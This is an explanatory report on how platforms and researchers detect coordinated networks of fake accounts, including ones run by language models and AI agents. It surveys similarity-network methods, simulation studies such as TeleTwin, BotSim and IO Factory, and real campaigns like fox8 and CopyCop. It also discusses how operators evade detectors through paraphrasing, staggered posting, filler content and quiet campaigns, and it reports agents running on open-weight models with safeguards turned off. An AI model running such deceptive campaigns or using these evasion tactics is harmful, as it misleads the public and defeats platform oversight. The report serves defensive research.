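An operator who hosts a model controls the wording of every post, but the platform can see how the accounts that publish those posts signed up, when they are active and what they share. It can use this data to look for signs that the same people run many of the accounts, which is called *coordination detection*. Much of this detection works the same whether a person or a model wrote the text, although some of the best-known methods rely on accounts repeating the same words.

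### What the platforms ban

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which applies to Facebook and Instagram, covers complex deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups that the same people control. Meta calls such deception *coordinated inauthentic behavior* when it is particularly sophisticated, when false identities are central to the operation, and when the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". If the operators also work from a different country than their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference.

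The definition doesn't mention whether the posts are true or who wrote them, and Meta applies it "agnostic of content or ideology". Facebook explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it acts on the behavior it sees, regardless of who the actors are or what they say. So a network of fake accounts breaks the rule even if people wrote every post and every word is true, while a genuine user who posts only chatbot output doesn't break it. This avoids a large problem with text detectors, which mostly flag AI-written posts by ordinary people.

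An earlier version of the policy also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has since dropped that condition. The current policy also allows for real people who get caught up in an operation, so Meta may remove the operators from a genuine group or page and let the uninvolved members stay. The distinction between operators and uninvolved members could be hard to apply to the Russian front organization in Latin America, because its local staff were apparently unwitting.

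### What the platform sees and what outsiders see

| Signal | What it can look like | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration data | Many accounts with the same phone number or a batch of similar email addresses | The platform |
| Devices and network addresses | Forty accounts that log in from one phone | The platform |
| Timing | Accounts that post within seconds of each other, day after day | Anyone who can collect the posts |
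| Shared links | Accounts that keep linking to the same obscure sites | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Copied text | The same message from accounts that claim to be strangers | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Amplification | Accounts that keep sharing or replying to the same posts | Mostly anyone, though platforms may hide likes |

A language model directly removes only one of these signals, copied text. It can write fifty versions of a message and fifty profile descriptions with little more effort than it takes to write one of each. It doesn't provide separate phones for the accounts. Operators can buy phones, rent network addresses and schedule posts at random times, but they could do all of that before language models.

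Outsiders have to work with public behavior. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a free toolkit that links Twitter accounts when they retweet the same tweet, post identical or similar text, share the same link, or reply to the same tweet. One match is weak evidence of coordination, because thousands of strangers may share a popular article. The argument for using links is that strangers are unlikely to repeatedly share the same ones within a short time of each other.

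### How a similarity network works

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this idea into a general method. They used it, for example, on tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organization in Syria that was a target of disinformation campaigns. The steps were:

1. Choose a behavior that independent users would rarely have in common, in this case retweeting the same tweets. Leave out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, since they provide too little evidence.
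2. Make a table with a row for each account and a column for each tweet, and record which accounts retweeted what.
3. Give rare tweets more weight than popular ones.
4. Compute how similar each pair of rows is.
5. Keep only the most similar pairs, here the top 0.5%, and draw a link between the accounts in each.
6. Treat every group of linked accounts as a cluster, and have a person inspect it.

The usual weighting, called TF-IDF, multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that share the feature. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two rows a and b:

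similarity = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

It is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts with the same features in the same proportions.

Suppose two accounts each post ten links, eight of which match. Without weighting, their similarity is 8 / (√10 × √10), or 0.8. Now suppose that, out of 10,000 accounts, 1,000 posted each of the matching links and only ten posted each of the others. The matching links get a weight of 2.3 and the others 6.9, and the similarity drops to 0.31. If the matching links are the rare ones instead, it rises to 0.97. Weighting therefore makes two accounts that link to the same big newspaper look much less alike than two that promote the same unknown website.

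If the operator stops posting links, both rows are empty, and the investigator has to find some other behavior that the accounts share.

Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to use a language model (GPT-2, at the time) to reword their messages. They thought reworded tweets would probably keep the same hashtags, because campaigns use hashtags to reach their audience. So they linked accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, this method found 1,809 accounts. They also looked at images, which rewording doesn't affect. Among tweets about the Hong Kong protests, they found 315 accounts in three clusters that kept posting the same pictures. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them.

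Account names can also reveal coordination. One group of six accounts passed seven Twitter handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and tried to collect political donations from both sides.

### Coordinated accounts can be genuine

The largest cluster in one day of the hashtag data had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever somebody died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but they appear to have belonged to activists who had agreed to let an app post for them. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether coordination is authentic or what its purpose is. The "share" buttons on news sites can also lead strangers to post identical messages.

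The cutoff in step 5 adds to this problem because it keeps the top 0.5% of pairs even on a day when there is no campaign. The method therefore requires a person to inspect the results.

Looking for automated accounts wouldn't be enough to identify coordinated ones either. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, a bot detector gave most of the coordinated accounts scores typical of humans.

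Outsiders can therefore identify coordinated behavior much more easily than coordinated *inauthentic* behavior. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11 million tweets about the 2019 British election. They labeled accounts as coordinated if their similarity was in the top 1%, but they could not tell whether those accounts were fake. For accounts known to be fake, they had to use data from state-backed operations that a platform had already caught and taken down.

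### Testing detectors on campaigns with known members

Takedown data contain only the operations that somebody found, so researchers can't use them to measure how many a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels had posted in English and Russian between March and August 2025, about a fifth of them on the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. A Telegram channel is a one-way feed to subscribers, and other channels can forward its messages. They then inserted fake channels into their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

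Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about that day's headlines as cover. It also promoted the campaign's fictional message four times a day, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the posts. The researchers varied the wording, timing, links and number of channels to get 20 kinds of campaign, and generated each kind three times.

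They tried five detectors:

- *Identical text* looks for channels that post the same text within an hour.
- *Shared links* looks for the same link within an hour.
- *Synchrony* looks for channels that post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict.
- *Word overlap* looks for posts within six hours of each other with a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.6.
- *Semantic similarity* compares posts by meaning, like the search of stored outputs that Krishna and colleagues proposed, and looks for a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 within six hours. Its model is multilingual, so an English post can match a Russian translation.

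For channels i and j with nᵢ and nⱼ posts and cᵢⱼ matching pairs of posts, the strength of the tie is:

wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the division, big news channels scored highest, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts.

The table shows AUROC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for some of the campaigns. Unless the table shows otherwise, the campaigns had ten channels, four messages a day and no links.

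| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Word overlap | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, all within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, all within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
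| Half English and half Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased vague rumor, spread out, one message a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague rumor in each channel's own voice, spread out, one message a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Detection methods that rely on identical text, shared links or synchronized posting each work perfectly or nearly so until the operator removes that signal, and then they do no better than guessing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that an operator with a language model can remove all three signals without losing anything. This is true of rewording, but operators never needed a language model to stagger their posts, and dropping links makes some operations less effective. CopyCop, for instance, exists to get people to read stories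 on its fake news sites, and it can't send them there without links.

Semantic similarity did much better. It ranked nearly every campaign channel above every genuine one whenever the campaign posted four messages a day, even during the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when genuine channels were posting the most. Switching between languages didn't help the campaigns avoid detection either.

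### Quiet campaigns

The quiet campaigns posted one message a day per channel and used vague rumors, such as one about a new humanitarian corridor. Detection still reached a high AUROC of 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found only one campaign channel on average. When each channel restated the rumor in its own voice, the top-ten lists for all three versions of the campaign contained about one campaign channel in total.

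A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each campaign message matches exactly one post from every other campaign channel, and the cover posts match nothing. A loud channel publishes 14 posts a day, four of which match, so each tie is 4/14 and the score is about 1.4. A quiet channel has one match in 11 posts, so its score is about 0.45. Among the real channels for which Antonakaki and Ioannidis give figures, the median score was 0.14 and the top tenth scored above 0.44. A quiet campaign channel therefore scores about as high as the real channels that most resemble each other.

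The word-overlap detector did surprisingly well on the quiet rumor in different voices, with the same AUROC as semantic similarity. This may partly be an accident of the software, which used the original text when the model failed to rewrite a message. As a result, 3% to 6% of the messages in campaigns of this type were exact copies. The word-overlap detector could match copies up to six hours apart, while the identical-text detector would miss any more than an hour apart.

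### Which real channels the detectors flagged

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the campaign channels and counted the real channels it flagged. For the loud campaigns, the semantic similarity detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the quiet rumor in different voices, it flagged 16.6%, or roughly four real channels for every campaign channel caught. Campaign channels made up about 5% of this test population, probably far more than on a real platform.

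The errors were uneven across types of channel. Semantic similarity flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. The word-overlap detector had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones during the war.

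These percentages are imprecise because there were only eight Israeli channels. But the reversal suggests that neither detector was reacting to political opinions as such. The channels most likely to be flagged were those that relay the same agencies or echo each other, and which channels do that depends on the news and on how a detector measures similarity. A platform that suspended channels on this evidence would still suspend a much larger share of channels in some political communities than in others.

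These tests used only public messages, so they don't show how well Telegram could detect fake channels using its own login records. The fake channels also had only two weeks of history, while real operations often use old accounts. Old accounts could be harder to distinguish from genuine channels, although they also give investigators more posts to compare.

### Why every detector failed inside the simulation

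Genuine channels in the real data couldn't react to the campaign, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation, also called TeleTwin, as a harder test. Qwen2.5 played 100 of the channels, each with a description and sample posts from the real one, while 20 state-affiliated channels replayed their actual messages. The researchers then added campaign channels and let the simulated channels read, forward and restate the campaign's posts.

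No detector worked. Semantic similarity had perfectly detected the same kind of paraphrased campaign in real data, but here its AUROC was 0.57 to 0.61. At the threshold that caught 80% of the campaign, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The main reason was that the simulated channels were far too alike. They all read the same official news and one model wrote all their posts, so they kept producing nearly the same message. Their median semantic score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. By the rough calculation above, a loud campaign channel scores about 1.4, so an ordinary simulated channel looked several times more coordinated than a channel in an actual campaign.

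The campaign channels also published more cover posts in the simulation, about 45 a day instead of ten. Antonakaki and Ioannidis consider this a much smaller factor, but it may matter a good deal outside the simulation. Four matching messages among roughly 50 posts give a score of about 0.4, slightly below the estimate for the quiet campaign that the detector struggled to find in real data. A self-hosted model can produce filler at almost no cost, and CopyCop already publishes large amounts of it. Testing a loud campaign with that much filler in the real data would show whether the filler can hide it.

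The simulation reproduced the daily rise and fall in real channels' attention to the conflict well (a correlation of 0.86), although nobody told the simulated channels that a war had begun. On the war's first day, however, their messages about the conflict only doubled, while the real channels' increased more than tenfold. A simple classifier could also separate simulated posts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.96. A detector's failure against this simulated background therefore reveals little about how it would perform on Telegram today. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real channels could become more alike as more of them write with language models. That seems plausible, but real channels would use different models and have different things to report, so they are unlikely to become as uniform as 100 copies of Qwen2.5.

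When ordinary channels in the simulation followed campaign channels, between 10 and 15 of them restated the campaign's message in their own posts, and the semantic detector flagged many of these as members of the campaign. If real channels behave this way, detectors based on similar content will also flag people the campaign has persuaded.

### BotSim and the replies that never came

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied individual fake accounts by placing 1,000 simulated bots among 1,907 real Reddit accounts from six news communities. GPT-4o-mini ran the bots, whose task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics while also chatting about other news. The researchers also matched the bots' posting habits to those of real users, such as how often they posted and in how many communities.

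Detectors that used only these habits were 71% to 78% accurate, compared with 96% to 97% on an older set of Twitter bots. A detector that read only the posts was 51% accurate. Calling every account human would have been 66% accurate, so the first group beat that baseline by only 5 to 12 percentage points, and the posts-only detector fell below it. The best detector was 90% accurate and used the network of who replied to whom.

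Qiao and colleagues present this as evidence that relationships between users are necessary for finding such bots. But they had collected the human posts before the simulation began, so no human could reply to a bot. A detector could therefore learn to identify bots as the accounts humans never answer. When the researchers reversed the direction of some replies at random to imitate humans answering bots, accuracy fell, and it was lowest when they reversed half of them.

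The flaw may not invalidate the result, because people don't reply to bots much in real data either. In samples from three older Twitter datasets, human-to-bot interactions made up 0% to 15% of the total. BotSim therefore gives good evidence that a language model can disguise a bot's profile and posts, at least from these detectors, but much weaker evidence that the reply network would expose the bot, especially one that is good at starting conversations.

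Evidence from real networks is limited. The ChatGPT-run accounts described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* still followed each other in a dense network, as earlier fake accounts often did. A more careful operator could avoid this pattern.

### Agents that coordinate by themselves

In the campaigns so far, people planned the coordination. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, asked whether AI agents would coordinate on their own. They simulated a small social network of 50 agents, all running on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They assigned ten agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

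The ten campaign agents worked under three arrangements. In the first, they knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they knew both and met every five rounds to propose and adopt strategies.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
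| Similarity of the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the posts they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Agents coordinated almost as closely when they knew their teammates as when they held regular strategy meetings. The second row is particularly relevant to detection because it uses the same TF-IDF and cosine calculation as Pacheco and colleagues. Even agents that didn't know their teammates produced the kind of pattern that a similarity network is designed to detect.

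Two features of the experiment weaken its conclusions. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix describes the prompt that names the teammates as containing "explicit instructions for coordination". The jump after the agents learned who was on their team may therefore be partly due to those instructions. The comparison with ordinary agents also favors the experiment's conclusions, because the ordinary group mixes supporters and opponents of the campaign. Twenty genuine supporters of one candidate would share more of the same posts than a group split evenly between the two sides.

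The researchers didn't run a detector or ask the agents to avoid one. An operator could tell agents in the prompt not to re-share each other's posts too often, but this experiment can't show how well that would work. The experiment was also small, with three runs of each arrangement. With only ten agents, each had few teammates to re-share, which may have hidden differences between the arrangements.

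### IO Factory

Simulations have since grown much larger. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated entire campaigns, from studying the audience to revising the strategy, with up to 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts. Its main experiments had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 campaign accounts, and compared each run with a matching run without the campaign.

Each civilian had beliefs on a scale from 0 to 10. When a civilian saw a relevant post, the software changed the belief by:

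Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive an AI judge found the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is how easily that civilian changes, and r is a discount for seeing the same post again. The remaining factors are a rate set for each belief (λ), the direction the post pushes (d) and the judge's confidence (γ).

In runs with a campaign to reduce trust in public institutions, that trust fell by 0.34 points more than in runs without a campaign. Another campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. These changes follow from the formula, which shifts a civilian's views whenever the judge finds a post relevant and persuasive and the civilian has any trust in the post's source. Olejnik and colleagues say the results don't estimate how much a campaign would persuade real people.

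IO Factory is more useful as a record of a campaign. It stores who posted what, which civilians saw it and what happened next, whereas outside researchers can reconstruct only parts of this for a real operation. These records could help investigators practice or compare detection methods, but Olejnik and colleagues didn't test any detectors. Their own measure of coordinated posting was exactly 1.000 in every run of both main experiments, so it can't show whether some campaigns were better hidden than others. A single model, Gemma 4 31B, ran the accounts in the reported experiments, so anyone testing detectors on IO Factory should first check whether its civilians resemble each other as much as TeleTwin's simulated channels did.

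## Whether detecting coordination makes text detection unnecessary

Platforms ban networks of fake accounts for deception, whether a person or an AI writes the posts. If platforms can find these networks through their behavior, they may not need to recognize AI-written text. This is a good argument, but it applies mostly to platforms policing their own accounts. Outsiders see much less of an account's behavior, and operations like CopyCop publish on websites that no platform controls.

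### The argument for relying on behavior

Meta argues most directly that detecting coordination makes text detection unnecessary. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes behavioral and technical signals as a way to catch operators "regardless of how convincing their AI-generated content has become". In one of the report's best examples, which comes from fraud, Meta found about 575,000 accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, so a text detector would have had no text to analyze, and Meta believes the owners were probably storing them to use once they had aged.

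Campaigns that used self-hosted models provide more direct evidence. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that AI agents (programs that use a language model to operate software on their own) had run fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok for campaigns from Iran, China and Israel. A reprint of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes agents that ran on Chinese open-weight models, mostly with the safeguards turned off, and handled every stage from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Investigators still traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states and the two Israeli ones to private companies. The Jerusalem Post reported that one of the companies, IntelEye, said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek. IntelEye called this defensive research and denied running influence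 campaigns.

So self-hosting didn't protect these operators from exposure. But officials and researchers considered the campaigns crude, and the story doesn't explain how investigators caught them. The Iranian accounts had gained nearly 80,000 followers. The story could also only include campaigns that someone had noticed.

Posting times can reveal a coordinated network however well a model writes its posts. The Forward reported on a network of 1,300 fake profiles that posed as British users and argued about Scottish independence and Brexit. The whole network fell silent for 16 days while Iran's communications were down, then started posting pro-Iranian content. The finding comes from Cyabra, a company that sells this kind of detection.

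In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously monitor live traffic for statistically unlikely coordination. A platform that judges accounts by whether they are authentic and independent doesn't have to decide which posts are true. It also avoids flagging genuine users who write with AI.

### Where behavioral evidence runs short

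Schroeder and colleagues also describe how an operator could defeat such monitoring. A "swarm" of AI agents could give each account its own memory, slang and posting rhythm while all the accounts worked toward one goal. They also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots campaigns.

The evidence so far supports only part of this forecast. In the TeleTwin tests, rewording and staggering posts defeated the simpler detectors, but comparing posts by meaning still worked well until the campaign became very quiet. Meta has not yet seen criminals or influence operators use autonomous agents at scale, though it expects its advantage over them to be temporary.

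The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) treats much of the damage as already done. It cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of cases. That finding is a reason to worry about readers and perhaps about text detectors, but it doesn't affect signs of coordination such as forty accounts logging in from one phone.

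A small operation is harder to detect through coordination. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among 200 language-model agents with profiles based on Reddit users, then added 80 agents that argued against the majority. After 50 rounds, 35% of the simulated users opposed capitalism, compared with 2% without the added agents. Opposition to feminism barely changed. In a smaller simulation with 50 users, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised the opposing share from 10% to 43%.

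He and colleagues conclude that every account can look normal while the group is coordinated, and that a few very active agents can achieve as much as many moderate ones. Their simulated users may be far easier to persuade than real people, and they did not run a coordination detector. Still, coordination detection can miss an operation, because a similarity network has nothing to link when the operator runs a single popular account. A text detector might show that a model wrote that account's posts, but this wouldn't solve the problem, because plenty of genuine commentators use models too.

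Some operations also spread their stories through real people. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Jackson and Hendrix present an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who study Storm-1516, the Russian operation also known as CopyCop. Its influencers introduce a false story to communities that want to believe it, and people there repeat it in good faith. Removing fake accounts would leave most of this distribution chain intact.

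Fake news sites have no platform login records, but their server and domain records can still expose coordination. Recorded Future, for example, used a shared server to connect CopyCop's sites to Dougan. An operator who rents a separate server for each site removes that clue, which leaves the articles as evidence.

False stories can also reach people through chatbots. In October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who heard the story from a chatbot may never have seen a fake account.

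### Who can still investigate in 2026

Relying on behavior works only if someone with access to the relevant data is looking, and outsiders have lost much of the access they once had.

DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, describes how platforms and independent researchers used to divide the work. Platforms removed networks on the basis of IP addresses, logins and device data, and often released the accounts' posts to the researchers, who could look for the same operation on other platforms. DiResta's former group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024. On October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that it had connected to China and Iran.

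In August 2026, X announced that it had taken down a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, its first public takedown of this kind in years. Of those accounts, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta welcomed the takedown but noted that technical signals can place a network in China without showing who runs it, whether the government directs it or whether anybody noticed its posts.

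Meta still publishes threat reports regularly, but less often. It lists reports for single quarters until early 2025, then one for the next two quarters, and since then one for each half-year. The August 2026 report covers the Russian operation Doppelganger and nine other influence operations. Meta also posts technical indicators that other investigators can use, and says qualified outside researchers can obtain data from the networks it removes.

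There are few public figures on the size of platforms' integrity teams, so outsiders can't easily tell whether less frequent reports mean fewer investigations. Headcount would also be an imperfect measure, because Meta is deploying more advanced AI systems for content enforcement, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data, including non-public data, for studying systemic risks in the EU. Fake-account networks could qualify as such a risk. But a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it could easily raise that objection to sharing the login and device signals it uses to catch fake accounts. The process also suits studies of past operations better than an urgent search for a current one.

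The US government has reduced its capacity to counter foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, no longer exists, and PolitiFact reported in March 2026 that the administration had gutted other offices that did similar work. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) had already described the government as pulling back from exposing campaigns while AI sped them up. Some capacity remains, since US intelligence helped investigate the agent-run campaigns.

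Outsiders have found ways to work with less data. Warren and Linvill measured Storm-1516's reach on X mainly with commercial tools that count posts without releasing their text. They counted how many posts mentioned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and how many of those also contained a word such as "yacht". The method works when a false story introduces a word that people hadn't connected with Zelensky before, but it can't show which accounts are fake.

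A platform with good internal data might not need text detection. Journalists and university researchers are more likely to need it, because the published text is often the best evidence they can get.

### How researchers found the fox8 botnet

The fox8 botnet of 2023 is a useful early case because the researchers needed both text and behavior to find it. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and got 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the accounts that looked like bots kept linking to the same three websites, and the researchers found the 1,140 members of fox8 by collecting every account that linked to those sites.

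A phrase search started the investigation, and shared links then defined the network. On average, only about 3% of a bot's tweets linked to the three sites, so a single tweet would usually not have shown the bot's connection to them. The sites were also connected to each other, since their owner had registered the three domains within two days and all three pointed to the same IP address.

The automated tools did badly. Botometer, a program that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated almost all the bots as human, perhaps partly because it predated ChatGPT. GPTZero scored every tweet near zero, including those in which the model called itself an AI. OpenAI's detector flagged those tweets, but its scores for the others spanned the whole scale.

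The accounts' interactions were more revealing. Two fox8 bots were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as two accounts in a comparison group of users who had posted the same phrase. A platform looking for unusual interactions could have used this pattern without knowing anything about ChatGPT.

The original phrase search would find fewer tweets if an operation ran its own model. About 81% of the telltale tweets were refusals to write harmful content, and an uncensored model would refuse much less often. Another 12% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. An uncensored model can still produce that kind of message, and CopyCop published one in which its model said it couldn't visit external websites.

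### Training a classifier on accounts already caught

Yang and Menczer called for specialized detectors trained on more bots caught in the field. Text and behavior could support each other as follows:

1. Investigators use devices, links or timing to identify part of a network, and confirm that the accounts are fake.
2. They collect those accounts' posts, along with posts by genuine users who discuss the same subjects and hold similar opinions.
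3. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. The classifier scores other accounts in the same conversations, combining all the posts from each account, and ranks them.
5. People review the accounts at the top of the list, using behavioral evidence again.

The comparison posts in step 2 need to cover the same topics as the fake accounts' posts. If the fake accounts all attack Zelensky and the genuine ones discuss football, the classifier will learn to recognize criticism of Zelensky and will flag genuine critics. Researchers already build suitable comparison groups for other purposes. For each state-backed campaign they studied, Di Marco and colleagues had data on other users who had posted the same hashtags at around the same time. A group chosen this way may still include undetected members of the operation, which would teach the classifier that some of the operation's posts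 are human.

Suppose a platform has confirmed 300 fake accounts and collected 20 posts from each. It trains a classifier on these 6,000 posts, the same number of machine-written posts that Dawkins and colleagues used for each classifier in their main tests. Another 700 accounts from the same operation are hidden among 100,000 accounts, each with 25 posts. Suppose also that the classifier does as well as the one for the heavily tuned Llama, which caught 27% of machine-written posts at a false positive rate of 1%.

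By the earlier calculations, flagging every account with at least four flagged posts would catch about 660 of the 700 fake accounts. It would also catch about 2,000 genuine accounts if a few formulaic writers cause all the false alarms. Reviewers would have about 2,600 accounts to check, a quarter of them fake. Without the classifier, fewer than one in a hundred of the accounts they checked would be fake. The list of flagged accounts would be useless for automatic bans but very helpful for deciding whom to investigate.

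With only two posts per account, the method is much weaker. Flagging every account with at least one flagged post would find about 330 of the 700, but also nearly 2,000 genuine accounts if the false alarms were spread evenly. Genuine users who post AI-written text could lengthen the list in both cases.

The procedure also depends on the operator keeping the same model. Dawkins and colleagues' classifiers did worse on text from fine-tuned models that weren't in their training data, and a takedown gives the operator a reason to change methods. Meta reported that after years of enforcement, the people behind Doppelganger kept the original operation going but also set up several smaller campaigns with different tactics.

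The accounts that investigators catch first, which supply the training examples, are likely to be the careless ones. The others may use another model or have human writers, so a classifier trained on these examples could find many similar accounts but miss the ones that matter more.

This procedure is inferred from laboratory results, and nobody appears to have published a field test of it on an influence operation. The nearest parallel is a fraud case in which Meta removed a network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts in Uganda that impersonated charities. Meta then set up continuous detection based on a combination of donation requests, payment links and signs of coordination, using what it knew about the network to detect both content and behavior. However, Meta did not report the detector's accuracy, and requests for money are much easier to recognize than a private model's style.

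### Finding, confirming, attributing and labeling

Behavior is the better starting point for a platform trying to find an unknown network. Behavioral detection works across languages and models, requires no samples, and can expose accounts before they post. Text classifiers are poorly suited to this task because so many ordinary users also write with AI. Simple text searches can still find networks, as fox8 and CopyCop showed, and are especially useful to people outside the platform.

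Text becomes more valuable once an account is already under suspicion. The odds that the account belongs to the operation change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of the operation's accounts flagged / share of genuine accounts flagged)

Suppose behavioral evidence gives even odds that an account belongs to the operation, and a text test flags 94% of the operation's accounts and 2% of genuine ones. A flag raises the probability to about 98%. If another 10% of genuine accounts post enough AI text to be flagged, it raises the probability to only about 89%. At that 12% false-positive rate, an account that started at 1% would rise to only about 7%. These calculations assume that the behavioral and textual evidence are independent among the operation's accounts and among genuine ones. That assumption would fail if, for instance, both kinds of evidence resulted from automated posting software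 that legitimate businesses also use.

Investigators can use text without trying to determine who or what wrote it. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used Claude to sort the posts of suspected Iranian accounts on Bluesky by narrative. Sorting posts this way helps establish what a suspected network is trying to achieve, but a shared narrative alone doesn't show that an account is fake.

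Working out who is behind a network (attribution) requires different evidence. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) examined PRISONBREAK, a network of fake X profiles that targeted Iran and whose activity appeared to follow Israel's military campaign of June 2025. After reviewing other explanations, the researchers judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found two networks of pro-Iranian accounts on X but no evidence of state backing for either, and could not tell whether the motive was money or ideology.

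Identifying the model would add little here, because anyone can use open-weight models. Chinese police teams reported experimenting with DeepSeek-R1, and an Israeli company ran its agents on DeepSeek. An investigator who blamed China after recognizing DeepSeek's style in posts about Israeli politics would have been wrong.

An account's behavior can't replace a text detector or a watermark for labeling a single post as AI-written, because a fake account may copy a person's post and a genuine account may publish AI-written text. No available method can reliably identify a tweet from a private fine-tuned model as AI-written, but a platform can ban the account for belonging to a fake network without knowing whether AI wrote the tweet.

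### Whether the campaigns change opinion

How much a missed network matters depends on whether influence operations work. Researchers have better evidence that AI increases the operations' output than that the operations work. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve both quantity and quality but considers the effect on public opinion an open question.

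Older operations give reason to doubt that influence operations have much impact. Schroeder and colleagues cite an analysis of Russia's Twitter operation around the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The six networks that Twitter disclosed in October 2022 posted 705,864 tweets about the US midterms, and 84% of those tweets got no likes. DiResta sums up such cases by writing that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". PRISONBREAK also seems to have attracted limited genuine engagement, though some of its posts got tens of thousands of views.

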